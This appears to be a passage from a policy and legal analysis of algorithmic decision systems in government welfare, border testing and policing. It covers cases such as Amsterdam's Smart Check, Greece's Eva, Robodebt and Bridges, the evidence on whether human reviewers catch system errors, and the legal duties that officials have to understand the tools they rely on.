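Amsterdam's welfare department tried to do better when it built Smart Check, a machine-learning system that selected benefit applications for further investigation. This is the most useful case for separating the two explanations, because bad administration is a poor explanation for what went wrong.

Amsterdam trained the model on historical data but limited it to 15 data points, whereas Rotterdam had used hundreds. An employee checked each application that the model flagged. The city also tested for bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. It published a description in the Dutch government's algorithm register, where it promised to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for its citizens. According to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, the city consulted the people concerned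 and chose an "explainable boosting machine". Such a model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so a reader can see how much each one raised the score.

The first version was biased against migrants and men. The city responded by reweighting the training data, which means counting some past cases more than others. Suppose the records cover 400 migrants and 600 other applicants, and that investigators found problems with 50 per cent of the migrants and 30 per cent of the others. The overall rate is 38 per cent. The developers can give both groups that rate with these weights:

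| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants, problem found | 200 | 0.76 | 152 |
| Migrants, no problem found | 200 | 1.24 | 248 |
| Others, problem found | 180 | 1.27 | 228 |
| Others, no problem found | 420 | 0.89 | 372 |

The weighted rate is 152 in 400 for migrants and 228 in 600 for the others, or 38 per cent for both, so the model can no longer learn from these records that migrants are riskier as a group. But the weights correct for an imbalance in old cases. If new applicants differ from old ones, or investigators have changed how they work, the same correction may be too strong and bias the model in the other direction.

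When Amsterdam tried its revised model on live applications, the model was biased against Dutch nationals and women. The city concluded that the system was neither fair nor effective and abandoned it, according to the Pulitzer Center. Officials had already spent a great deal of time and money on it. They later gave journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants, MIT Technology Review reported.

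The city found the problem during the pilot, before it came to depend on the model, and stopped. Good administration limited the harm but could not make the model work. The failure counts against learned fraud scores in a way that Robodebt does not, because nobody could have found the new bias by reading the model's rules.

Amsterdam's pilot is only one case, and the city's decision doesn't show that its caseworkers are fairer than the model. Their judgements may also be biased, and few cities test caseworkers' judgements as thoroughly as Amsterdam tested its software.

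### A system that learned from its own tests

In the summer of 2020, Greece wanted to admit tourists without importing too many cases of Covid-19. It could test only about 17 per cent of the roughly 41,830 households that arrived or passed through each day, according to Medical Xpress (2021). From 6 August to 30 October, a machine-learning system called Eva chose which travellers to test.

Eva used reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by acting and learning from the results. It grouped travellers by country, region, age and gender, and estimated from recent tests how common infection was in each group. It gave many of the tests to groups with high estimates, but kept some for groups with little data. It revised its estimates when the results came in.

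The invented housing-benefit agency had no exploratory tests like Greece's when its retrained model rated northerners as twenty times as risky as southerners. Suppose 3 per cent of travellers from one region are infected, and Greece has tested only ten people from another region, all of them negative. Moving 100 tests from the first region to the second means missing about three infected people, but it lets Greece learn whether it has overlooked an outbreak in the second.

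Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have found, according to Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021). It found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies that use countries' published infection figures, which is a fairer comparison because no sensible government would test at random if it knew where infection was common. The system also gave the government early warning of risky regions, so that it could require a negative test before travel. The researchers estimate that this kept out 6.7 per cent more infected travellers in the peak season, Nature Asia reports.

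These figures come from *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, who designed Eva with the Greek government. They had an interest in Eva's success and had to estimate what other policies would have found. But they made their code public, according to Penn LDI.

Border testing was a much easier problem than welfare fraud. A laboratory could soon tell whether a traveller was infected, whatever an official thought of her. A wrong guess usually meant only a swab for the traveller, while in the Netherlands it could lead to a family losing its home. Eva sorted people by the country they came from, which resembles the Dutch model's use of citizenship, but infection really did vary by place, and Greece kept testing whether its estimates were still right.

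### Bad rules and cheap accusations

| Case | Kind of system | Main fault | People affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Coded | Treated uneven earnings as even | 381,000 paid money back | Unlawful; A$1.2 billion settlement |
| Michigan | Apparently coded | Found fraud with no human check | About 37,000 | Refunds; US$20 million settlement |
| South African grant | Coded | Treated any deposit as income; used old databases | Possibly millions | Unconstitutional; appeal pending |
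| Dutch childcare benefits | Learned, with officials deciding | Biased scores, followed by harsh penalties | More than 20,000 parents | Government resigned |
| Amsterdam | Learned, with officials deciding | Bias changed direction in the pilot | Applicants in the pilot | City stopped |
| Greek border tests | Learned | No comparable failure reported | Over 40,000 households a day | More infections found |

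RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* quotes the economist Nataliya Ilyushina as saying "it is not the machine that failed". She blamed people for not recognising the machine's limits. The Royal Commission put more weight on automation itself. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission as calling the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did".

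The two views are compatible. People chose averaging and ignored the lawyers, but a caseworker who had to open each file would have sent far fewer letters, and she might have noticed that the woman in the example had lost her job mid-year. Automation let the agency accuse people with little effort, while disproving an accusation remained as hard as before. That danger exists whether programmers write the rule or fit it to data.

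These failures fit Calo and Citron's argument about lost expertise less well than the Arkansas failure does. Australian officials could understand averaging, and South Africa's agency knew that its bank check was crude. Officials in both countries lacked the willingness, or perhaps the freedom, to act on what they knew, and more technical expertise would not have fixed that.

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, a clear way to have them reviewed, and publication of the rules so that outside experts could examine them. The Australian Government accepted 56 of the recommendations, at least in principle. But the legal scholar Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of schemes like Robodebt.

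### Cases that never reach a court

Coded rules caused three of the four scandals, but this does not show that they are more dangerous than learned systems, because governments may use many more of them. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose governments run 900 coded systems and 100 learned ones, and that 2 per cent of the coded systems and 6 per cent of the learned ones fail badly. There would be 18 coded failures and 6 learned ones, the same three-to-one ratio as among the scandals, even though the learned systems would fail three times as often.

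Failures of learned systems may also be harder to notice. Someone who got a Robodebt letter knew how much the government wanted and could check it against her payslips, whereas people in Rotterdam could not tell whether the city's model had flagged them. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, who had unusual access to that model, found that scores rose for struggling mothers and for migrant men in crowded neighbourhoods, and saw internal reports of poor accuracy overall. But they had no accuracy figures for subgroups, so they could not establish whether the model was less accurate for some groups.

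Successes are hard to count for a different reason. When a system pays the right benefit on time, nobody sues, and journalists have little to write about. Most of Denmark's automated property valuations, for example, may be fine. Known successes are often reported by people with a reason to publicise them. Eva's designers wrote a prize-winning paper about it, according to INFORMS's *Interpretable O.R. for High-stakes Decisions*. A team whose system did no better than random testing would probably not have entered the competition.

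A public auditor could correct for much of this by choosing systems at random from an official register instead of waiting for complaints. Investigators could examine a random sample of each system's cases, including people the system had not flagged, and compare the errors with those officials make on similar cases. The Royal Commission recommended a body with the power to audit automated decisions, and the Dutch regulator already monitors algorithms. Either kind of body could do this work.

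## Whether a human reviewer keeps the decision in official hands

Nobody checked Michigan's automated fraud findings, and the inquiry into Robodebt blamed part of the harm on taking people out of the process. An obvious remedy is to have an official review a system's recommendation before the agency acts on it.

Human review appeals to lawmakers for several reasons. The legislature gave the power to officials, and with a reviewer in place an official still appears to use it. The reviewer can consider facts that the system lacks, such as a flood that destroyed someone's payslips, and a court can question her afterwards. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge was free to disagree with the COMPAS risk score. Requiring a reviewer also lets lawmakers permit a system without first settling whether it works well.

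All of this assumes that the reviewer makes up her own mind. If she approves whatever appears on her screen, she is only signing decisions made by the system.

### Article 22C and the reviewer

In Britain, the reviewer's role affects what rights people have. The UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, used to ban wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, apart from narrow exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed it to mostly allow them with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

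Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C has required an agency that makes such a decision to tell the person about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. But these duties apply only to decisions taken with "no meaningful human involvement."

Article 22C gives a woman all four safeguards if the housing-benefit agency's software stops her payments by itself, but none if an official first reads her file, thinks about it and agrees with the software. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that this holds even when AI materially influences the outcome. She can still appeal to a tribunal, and the agency remains legally responsible. But she may never learn that a score was involved, which makes it harder to know what to appeal against.

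Much therefore depends on the word "meaningful", which the Act does not define. It only requires people applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics). European data protection authorities were more specific in their 2018 guidance, which said the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published draft guidance on the new test in March 2026.

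Ministers can also settle the question for particular kinds of case by making regulations, which Parliament must approve. They could use this power to rule out token reviews or to declare that a quick check is enough. The Act already requires less of the intelligence services, because it treats their decisions as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. Under that wording, it seems to be enough that an officer could have stepped in, even if the officer never opened the file.

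The EU's highest court was stricter in the 2023 SCHUFA case. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides. British courts do not have to follow this ruling. If they followed it, an agency could not avoid the rules on automated decisions just by having an official sign off a fraud score that she nearly always follows.

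### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal rules depend more on what is at stake. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* dates from 2019, and the government last amended it on 24 June 2025, according to its page on *Progress on AI in government*. The directive covers even systems that only assist the official who makes the final decision, as the *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains, so a department cannot avoid it by adding a reviewer.

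Each department has to complete the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risks and 41 about how the department will manage them. The score puts a system at one of four impact levels, from I (little) to IV (very high). The 2023 text of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making let systems at levels I and II decide without direct human involvement, and required a person to make the final decision at levels III and IV. The draft for the latest revision, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept that division. It also required departments to record when people override a system, and to use those records to find and fix problems. Under current guidance, the extent of human involvement still rises with the level.

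According to the *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, systems at level II and above need peer review. Under both the 2023 text and the draft, a department had to consult at least one qualified expert, or two at level IV, and publish the review or a summary. Staff training requirements also rise with the level. In 2023 they started at level II with documentation and went up to recurring courses at level IV, where departments also had to verify completion. The draft proposed some training at every level.

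The weak point is the questionnaire, which departments complete themselves. A system with a raw score of 95 out of 169, or 56 per cent, is at level III. If the department scores at least 80 per cent on the questions about managing risks, it can take 15 per cent off the raw score. This leaves about 81 points, or 48 per cent, which puts the system at level II, where it may decide alone. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so a department can get a lower risk score by knowing less about the system's risks.

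### Green's objection

Both countries assume that a capable reviewer will catch a system's mistakes. Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials may disagree with an algorithm, and others require meaningful human input.

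Green's first criticism is that people cannot do what these policies require. They are bad at judging the quality of an algorithm's advice, and explanations and training do not reliably help. His second is that the policies therefore give false assurance, which makes faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about bias by saying that an official always decides. When something goes wrong, the official who followed the advice and the vendor whose system gave it can blame each other.

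Article 22C strengthens this criticism, because the claimant loses the safeguards written for automated decisions if a court accepts weak review as meaningful. The agency would still keep nearly all the convenience of automation. But the criticism depends on how reviewers behave, and the evidence on that is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests.

### Deference

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should lead one to reject it. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly in pilots and medical staff. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt concluded in a 2012 review that the effect was fairly robust across fields.

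Experiments on government decisions have given less support to the idea. In the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people to decide on teachers' contracts with the help of a score that other evidence contradicted. They told some participants that the score came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In two experiments with 605 and 904 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, had the same result.

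These results suggest that people do not defer to a score just because a machine produced it. They do not show that people resist bad advice, since the participants may have trusted both sources too much. A written exercise cannot reproduce months of work with a tool that is usually right. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that officials could become more deferential as they get used to such systems.

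Language models may make the problem worse because they supply an argument as well as an answer. In a 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The trial was small, and diagnosing a patient is different from checking a benefit claim. But all the doctors had taken 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. That is discouraging for policies that rely on training, or that, like the EU's AI Act, call for overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

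Figures from some agencies show that officials rarely overrule the system. Polish job centres used a scored questionnaire to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Spanish police accepted about 95 per cent of the risk levels that the VioGén system gave to victims of domestic violence.

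An override rate is hard to interpret on its own. Clerks would seldom need to correct a system that was seldom wrong, and frequent corrections may be bad ones. Suppose an official reviews all 1,350 people flagged at the low threshold in the housing-benefit example, of whom 400 really are overpaid:

| What the reviewer does | Flags removed | Overpayments still found | Correctly paid people still flagged | Remaining flags that are right |
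|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| Removes flags at random | 540 | 240 | 570 | 30% |
| Removes flags after checking the evidence | 540 | 360 | 450 | 44% |

The second and third reviewers both overrule the system 40 per cent of the time, but only the third improves its accuracy. The agency would get better results by replacing the second reviewer with the high threshold, which finds 250 overpayments and wrongly flags only 190 people.

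### Selective use

A reviewer may also follow a system more readily when it confirms what she already believes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. In their second experiment, participants were more likely to act on a teacher's low score when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the score came from an algorithm or an expert.

The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, officials can learn to avoid selective adherence, though other agencies will want a way to teach this that does not depend on a national scandal.

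Since 2011, Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and the default for people at low or moderate risk has been release without money bail. Albright (2019) found that judges were more likely to override this default for black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. The judges' discretion was supposed to protect defendants from a crude score, but it reduced the benefit some of them got from a favourable one.

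A reviewer can also fail to correct a bias in the system. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2025 on an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from a fair one.

Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They answer calls about suspected abuse or neglect and use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied four years of their decisions. The share of cases investigated differed by 9 percentage points between black and white children, compared with the 20 points that would have resulted if staff had always followed the score. In interviews, staff said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for things they thought the tool got wrong.

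Selective use is harder to correct than simple deference because it doesn't show in a single file, where the decision to follow the score may look reasonable. To detect it, an agency has to compare overrides across groups of people, which it can do only if it records each override, as Canada's draft required.

### Time, evidence and the price of disagreeing

Some reviewers fail because the agency has given them an impossible job, most plainly when it allows them too little time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had used software to help reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. At 1.2 seconds per claim, a reviewer could finish all 1,350 flagged housing-benefit claims in 27 minutes. If she took half an hour over each, she would need 675 hours, or about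 four months of full-time work.

Agencies often automate to avoid the cost of human review. In the Danish return-to-work programme that Roehl and Crompvoets studied, caseworkers handle every case, and the area has about 120,000 decisions a year. Reviewing each decision for ten minutes would take 20,000 hours a year, the work of roughly a dozen full-time staff. If a legislature requires review but doesn't fund it, each review will probably take closer to 1.2 seconds than ten minutes.

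A reviewer also needs evidence that the system did not use. If she sees only the score and the data behind it, she can spot a typing error but will not learn that an employer reported the claimant's wages late. South Africa's grant appeals failed in this way, because applicants could not submit new evidence.

Allegheny's staff did have other evidence, since they spoke to the callers and could look up a family's records. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to disagree, and although nobody had told them which scores were affected. The study contradicts the strongest version of Green's claim because these officials did catch a system's errors in ordinary work, but it does not show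 that they caught most of them.

Some officials won't reject a recommendation if doing so takes extra effort or carries a risk. Polish clerks rarely changed a result, partly because they lacked time and feared repercussions from their supervisors. In Britain, immigration officials had to give written reasons for rejecting a recommendation from one enforcement tool but not for accepting it, according to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024. An agency has a fair reason to ask officials to explain overrides, since an unexplained one could hide prejudice. It could ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, so that agreeing is no easier than disagreeing.

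An agency can fix all three problems by hiring more reviewers, letting them contact claimants, and no longer treating disagreement as a mistake. Deference can probably be reduced but not eliminated. One way to reduce it is to have the reviewer write down her own view before she sees the score, though this loses much of the time the system was supposed to save.

### When overruling makes decisions worse

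The opposite worry is that reviewers override the system too often. If the system is more accurate than the official, each override risks replacing a good decision with a worse one, and may harm a claimant the system would have taken no action against.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation and found that 90 per cent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked and reacted less to dramatic events. This suggests that an agency should be selective about who may override a system, which is hard to reconcile with laws that give every official the same discretion.

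Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) similarly found that, on average across 106 experiments in many fields, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. As systems improve, more agencies may therefore find that human review makes their decisions worse.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received risk assessments in randomly chosen cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found that the assessments did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, but that replacing the judge with the assessments or a language model would have made the decisions less accurate. The studies differ in their courts, tools and measures of a good decision, so neither result settles what another agency should expect.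 A newer language model might also do better than the one in the trial.

Some overrides that look like mistakes reflect disagreements about goals. Virginia gave judges risk scores to use when sentencing people for serious crimes. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often showed leniency to young defendants, even though young people are more likely to reoffend. This leniency would be an error if the judge's only job were to predict reoffending, but many people think the young are less to blame for what they do, and a judge may legitimately take that into account. Before an agency counts an override as a mistake, it has to ask whether the system was built to consider everything the law requires.

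One of the better arguments for keeping officials involved is that they can protect considerations that a prediction leaves out, even if they are poor at improving the prediction. This suggests that an official should have more freedom to disagree about what to do with a family than about how likely a payment is to be wrong.

### Making the agency prove that review works

Green proposes instead moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. As in Wang and colleagues' proposal on predictive systems, the agency carries the burden of proof.

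This avoids relying on one busy official to notice a fault in a model's design. But public review of every system would be slow, and a small city might not have the staff to produce the evidence. And if only the new method has to pass a test, a bad existing one may stay in use untested. Green's demand is easiest to defend for systems that can do serious harm, and it would be fairer if the agency tested its current practice in the same way.

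Reviewers are not hard to test. Airport security software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images to see whether staff notice them. The housing-benefit agency could similarly mix 50 claims that it knows the system wrongly flagged into its reviewers' ordinary work, and remove them before anyone loses money. If reviewers catch 40, the agency has some evidence that they are doing their job, but if they catch only five, it should not tell a court that their involvement is meaningful. The test should also include claims known to be correctly flagged, because a reviewer who rejects every flag would catch all 50 errors.

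Canada's peer review asks experts to examine a system before its launch, while a test of this kind would examine how officials use it afterwards. The British regulator could ask for the results of such a test when an agency says that its decisions fall outside Article 22C. A job description would not be enough evidence, because someone with authority to change a decision may still never change one for a good reason.

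Even a competent reviewer will miss some errors, so there is little reason to remove a person's safeguards because the reviewer is competent. The woman whose housing benefit stops needs to know about the algorithm's score whether or not an official agreed with it. Canada's directive is better on this point because it continues to apply however much the official does.

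## What an official must find out and understand before relying on a system

A reviewer must know something about a score to correct it, but it isn't obvious how much. Officials constantly rely on people whose work they couldn't check. A housing officer accepts a doctor's letter saying that a claimant can't climb stairs. A council closes a bridge because an engineer says it is unsafe, and a finance minister plans a budget around an economist's forecast. If that is acceptable, it seems odd to demand that officials understand a learned system before they use it. Brant Fries made roughly this point when he compared his care algorithm to a washing machine.

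### How a system differs from an expert

A doctor's letter and a fraud score differ in who answers for mistakes. A doctor who writes careless letters can lose her licence, and a tribunal can ask her to explain what she wrote. A fraud score is not backed by a professional licence, and the company that built it usually owes its duties to the agency, not to the claimant. This difference is limited, because economists do not need a licence either, and an agency can require by contract that the vendor's statisticians give evidence about their model.

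An official may be able to learn more about a system's track record than about a doctor's. Hardly anyone measures how often a particular doctor's letters are right, whereas the housing-benefit agency can test its scoring system on 2,000 claims it has already investigated and count the mistakes. But the results hold only for the version tested and for people like those in the test.

An expert can also respond to new facts. If the housing officer learns that the claimant has since had a knee operation, she can ring the doctor, who may revise her opinion. A score won't reflect a fact that the system doesn't take as an input. A language model will answer almost any question, but its explanation of an earlier answer may not describe how it produced that answer.

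Experts also make many of their mistakes separately. Suppose two doctors each miss a certain illness in one patient out of ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will miss it in only one patient out of a hundred, so a second opinion catches most of what the first doctor missed. Running the same score twice adds nothing, because it misses the same people both times. Real doctors share some of their training and some of their mistakes, so a second opinion helps less than this example suggests. But an agency that applies one score to 10,000 people gets no second opinion at all unless it arranges a separate check.

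These differences are reasons for an official to be more careful with a system than with an expert, but they don't require her to learn the system's mathematics. She usually knows which question an expert answered, and she needs to know this about a system too. A doctor's letter saying that a man "cannot work" may mean that he cannot go back to roofing, or that he cannot do any job. An official who doesn't know which it means can't use the letter properly, however good the doctor is. Nor can she properly use a "risk" score without knowing whether it refers to mistakes, fraud or recovered money.

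English courts already expect officials to think about experts in this way. In Shala v Birmingham City Council (2007), a homelessness case, the council had preferred its own medical adviser's opinion to that of the applicant's doctors. The Court of Appeal criticised the council for failing to take into account that its adviser was not a psychiatrist and had never examined the applicant, limitations the council could have noticed without knowing any psychiatry.

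### The duty to inquire

English law also has a general rule about what decision-makers must find out, which comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside. The council had agreed to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensive schools, which do not. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, so it had to select pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was being unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

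The House of Lords ruled against the minister in 1976. As Huq explains, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

This duty to inquire is fairly undemanding. In Plantagenet Alliance (2014), a dispute over where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court said that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to look into and how far. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not just because further inquiries would have been sensible. The missing information must be so central that the decision is irrational without it.

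Huq argues that the duty covers AI systems as well as the facts of a case. If an authority relies heavily on a system's recommendation, whether its decision is rational may depend largely on the system's suitability and reliability. How much the authority must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. This seems right, because an official who stops a benefit has to ask whether the payment is wrong, and a high score helps her answer that only if she knows how often high scores are correct.

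Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that the ordinary standard is strict enough. According to Huq, Craig suggests that courts should review decisions more closely where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq replies that the ordinary standard already becomes more demanding as reliance on the system grows.

A hypothetical case shows where Huq and Craig might disagree in practice. Three agencies buy the same housing-benefit score. The first only reads the vendor's brochure, which gives the score's accuracy as 95.6 per cent. The second tests the score on its own benefit claims but does not compare results for the north and south of the city. The third does both. On Huq's view, the first agency has probably acted unlawfully if it relies heavily on the score, since flagging nobody would have been right 95 per cent of the time. The third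 is probably safe. The second might well survive the ordinary standard, because a reasonable agency could have been satisfied with a test of overall accuracy. If a flag can lead to someone losing her home, Craig's approach would let a court ask why the second agency did not compare the two areas.

The disadvantage of Craig's approach is that judges would have to assess statistical tests, which they are not trained to do. But the ordinary standard gives a careless agency a lot of leeway. Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, said in a lecture that judicial review is in some ways not yet well suited to scrutinising AI in administration.

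The Court of Appeal's judgment in Balajigari (2019) gives some support to a stricter reading. The Home Office had accused migrants of dishonesty because the earnings they reported to it differed from those on their tax returns. The court repeated that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is for the authority to have all the relevant material. Welfare agencies also often accuse people on the basis of mismatched records.

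The duty also applies when officials use language models to summarise evidence. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) examines such tools under public law and equality law. An official who reads only a summary of an asylum interview cannot tell what the summary leaves out. If it omits an account of torture, she may ask the right question and still lack the most important fact. Reasonable steps would at least include comparing a sample of summaries with the full interviews, and reading the full interview before refusing a claim.

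Automation bias is nearly the opposite of what Tameside requires, because it replaces "vigilant information seeking", a phrase quoted in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023).

### Room for exceptions

English law also forbids an authority to "fetter" its discretion by following a rule so rigidly that nobody can persuade it to make an exception. In British Oxygen v Minister of Technology (1971), a ministry had a policy of refusing investment grants for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords let the refusal stand, holding that an authority that handles many applications may have a rule as long as it is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

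A threshold is a rule of this kind, so the housing-benefit agency may have one. Its decisions would be hard to defend if staff had discretion over whether to suspend a payment but automatically suspended everyone above the threshold, or if the software could not record exceptions. A caseworker therefore has to know that she may depart from the score, and she has to understand its inputs well enough to recognise when a claimant tells her something it doesn't take into account. If a woman explains that her forms were late because she was in hospital, the caseworker needs to know that the model counts late forms against people but has no information about hospital stays.

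The rule against fettering discretion applies only where the law leaves an official a choice. If a statute fixes the exact amount of a benefit, the official has no discretion, and there is nothing wrong with a program that calculates the amount correctly and allows no exceptions.

### Checking for bias when the vendor will not help

Parliament can demand more than the common law does. Under the Equality Act 2010, public authorities in Great Britain must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal explained what this duty requires of an authority that uses someone else's software.

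South Wales Police used cameras to scan the faces of people in public places and compare them with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, whom the cameras had probably scanned twice in Cardiff, challenged the practice. He argued that the police had never properly checked the software for bias, though he did not claim that it was biased. A lower court saw "an air of unreality" in this argument because nobody had shown any bias. The Court of Appeal said the lower court had the reasoning backwards, since the duty to check exists to stop an authority from overlooking information about bias.

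The police relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. He classed 98.5 per cent of the people in the false alerts as "white north European", about the same share as in the correct ones. He concluded that he had seen no bias. The court rejected this evidence because he did not know who had walked past the cameras without causing an alert.

An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose the software gives 200 false alerts, 197 for white people and 3 for others, and 20,000 people walked past:

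| People who walked past | False alert rate, white people | False alert rate, others |
|---|---|---|
| 19,700 white, 300 others | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 19,900 white, 100 others | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The alerts are identical in both rows, but in the second row the software wrongly picks out people who are not white three times as often. To protect people's privacy, the police deleted the data of nearly everyone who did not match, so they could not tell which row described their situation.

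The vendor would not reveal what was in its training data, which it called commercially sensitive. One of its managers said the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that this was not enough to rule out bias. The court did not decide who was right. It held that the police had a duty they could not delegate, and that they had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias.

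The court also rejected two common excuses. It said that having officers confirm each match before anyone acted on it did not address what the police had failed to find out, and that people misidentify faces too. The police were running a trial, but the court said that gathering such information is, if anything, more important then.

The duty does not require the impossible, and an authority can often test for bias without the training data. In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory tested the police's software on volunteers. It found no statistically significant differences between ethnic groups at higher threshold settings, but more false matches for black people at lower ones. So an official needs to know both that someone has tested a system and whether her agency uses the same settings as the tester.

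Bridges requires more than Plantagenet Alliance, but only for characteristics that the Equality Act protects, such as race, sex and disability. The housing-benefit agency has no special duty to compare north and south as such, but it probably must compare them if most northerners belong to an ethnic minority, and it may also have to collect data it lacks. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines the Tameside duty and the equality duty as ways to challenge decisions that leave public bodies without such data.

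### Choices, data and assumptions

English courts ask mainly what the agency knew about a system, while Dutch and Italian courts have asked what an outsider could find out about it. An agency can hardly give outsiders information it doesn't have.

*Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017), a ruling by the Dutch Council of State (Raad van State), concerned permits for livestock farms near protected nature areas. Manure gives off ammonia, which adds nitrogen to the soil and damages some habitats. To get a permit, a farmer had to calculate the farm's effect with a government program called AERIUS. The program relied on a national plan that assumed nitrogen levels would fall enough to leave room for new farming. An environmental group challenged the permits and the assumptions behind them.

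The Council of State accepted that AERIUS made decisions more efficient and that a six-year plan needed assumptions. But the system was a "black box" to the environmental group, which put the group at a disadvantage in court. The responsible ministers therefore had to publish their choices, data and assumptions in full, in time and without being asked, so that others could assess and dispute them and judges could review the permits.

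The government had already published 190 factsheets, but Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, lists ten gaps that the court still found. For example, the government had not explained how it took into account that ammonia levels in the air had stopped falling, or how it had estimated the share of farms that would close. It had also used unpublished calculations to exempt very small sources of nitrogen from permits. All of these gaps concerned beliefs about the future that somebody had put into the program, rather than its code.

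Benhadi traces the rule to earlier cases about noise. In 2015, a minister argued that opponents of a road project could have made an appointment to look at the data. The court said that the minister should have supplied the data without being asked, or at least stated in the noise report where people could see it. Benhadi adds that an official has to know both what data goes into software and what the software does with it. In one case, somebody had entered a peak-noise correction that the rules did not allow, but the program did not use it, so the result was unaffected.

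The Italian Council of State went further in two rulings from 2019. Fasano's *Le decisioni automatizzate nella pubblica amministrazione* describes the first, which concerned secondary-school teachers whom the state had hired in a national recruitment drive and an algorithm had assigned to posts. Nobody could explain why the algorithm had sent some teachers with many years of service hundreds of kilometres away to areas they had never requested, while giving the places they wanted to teachers with less experience.

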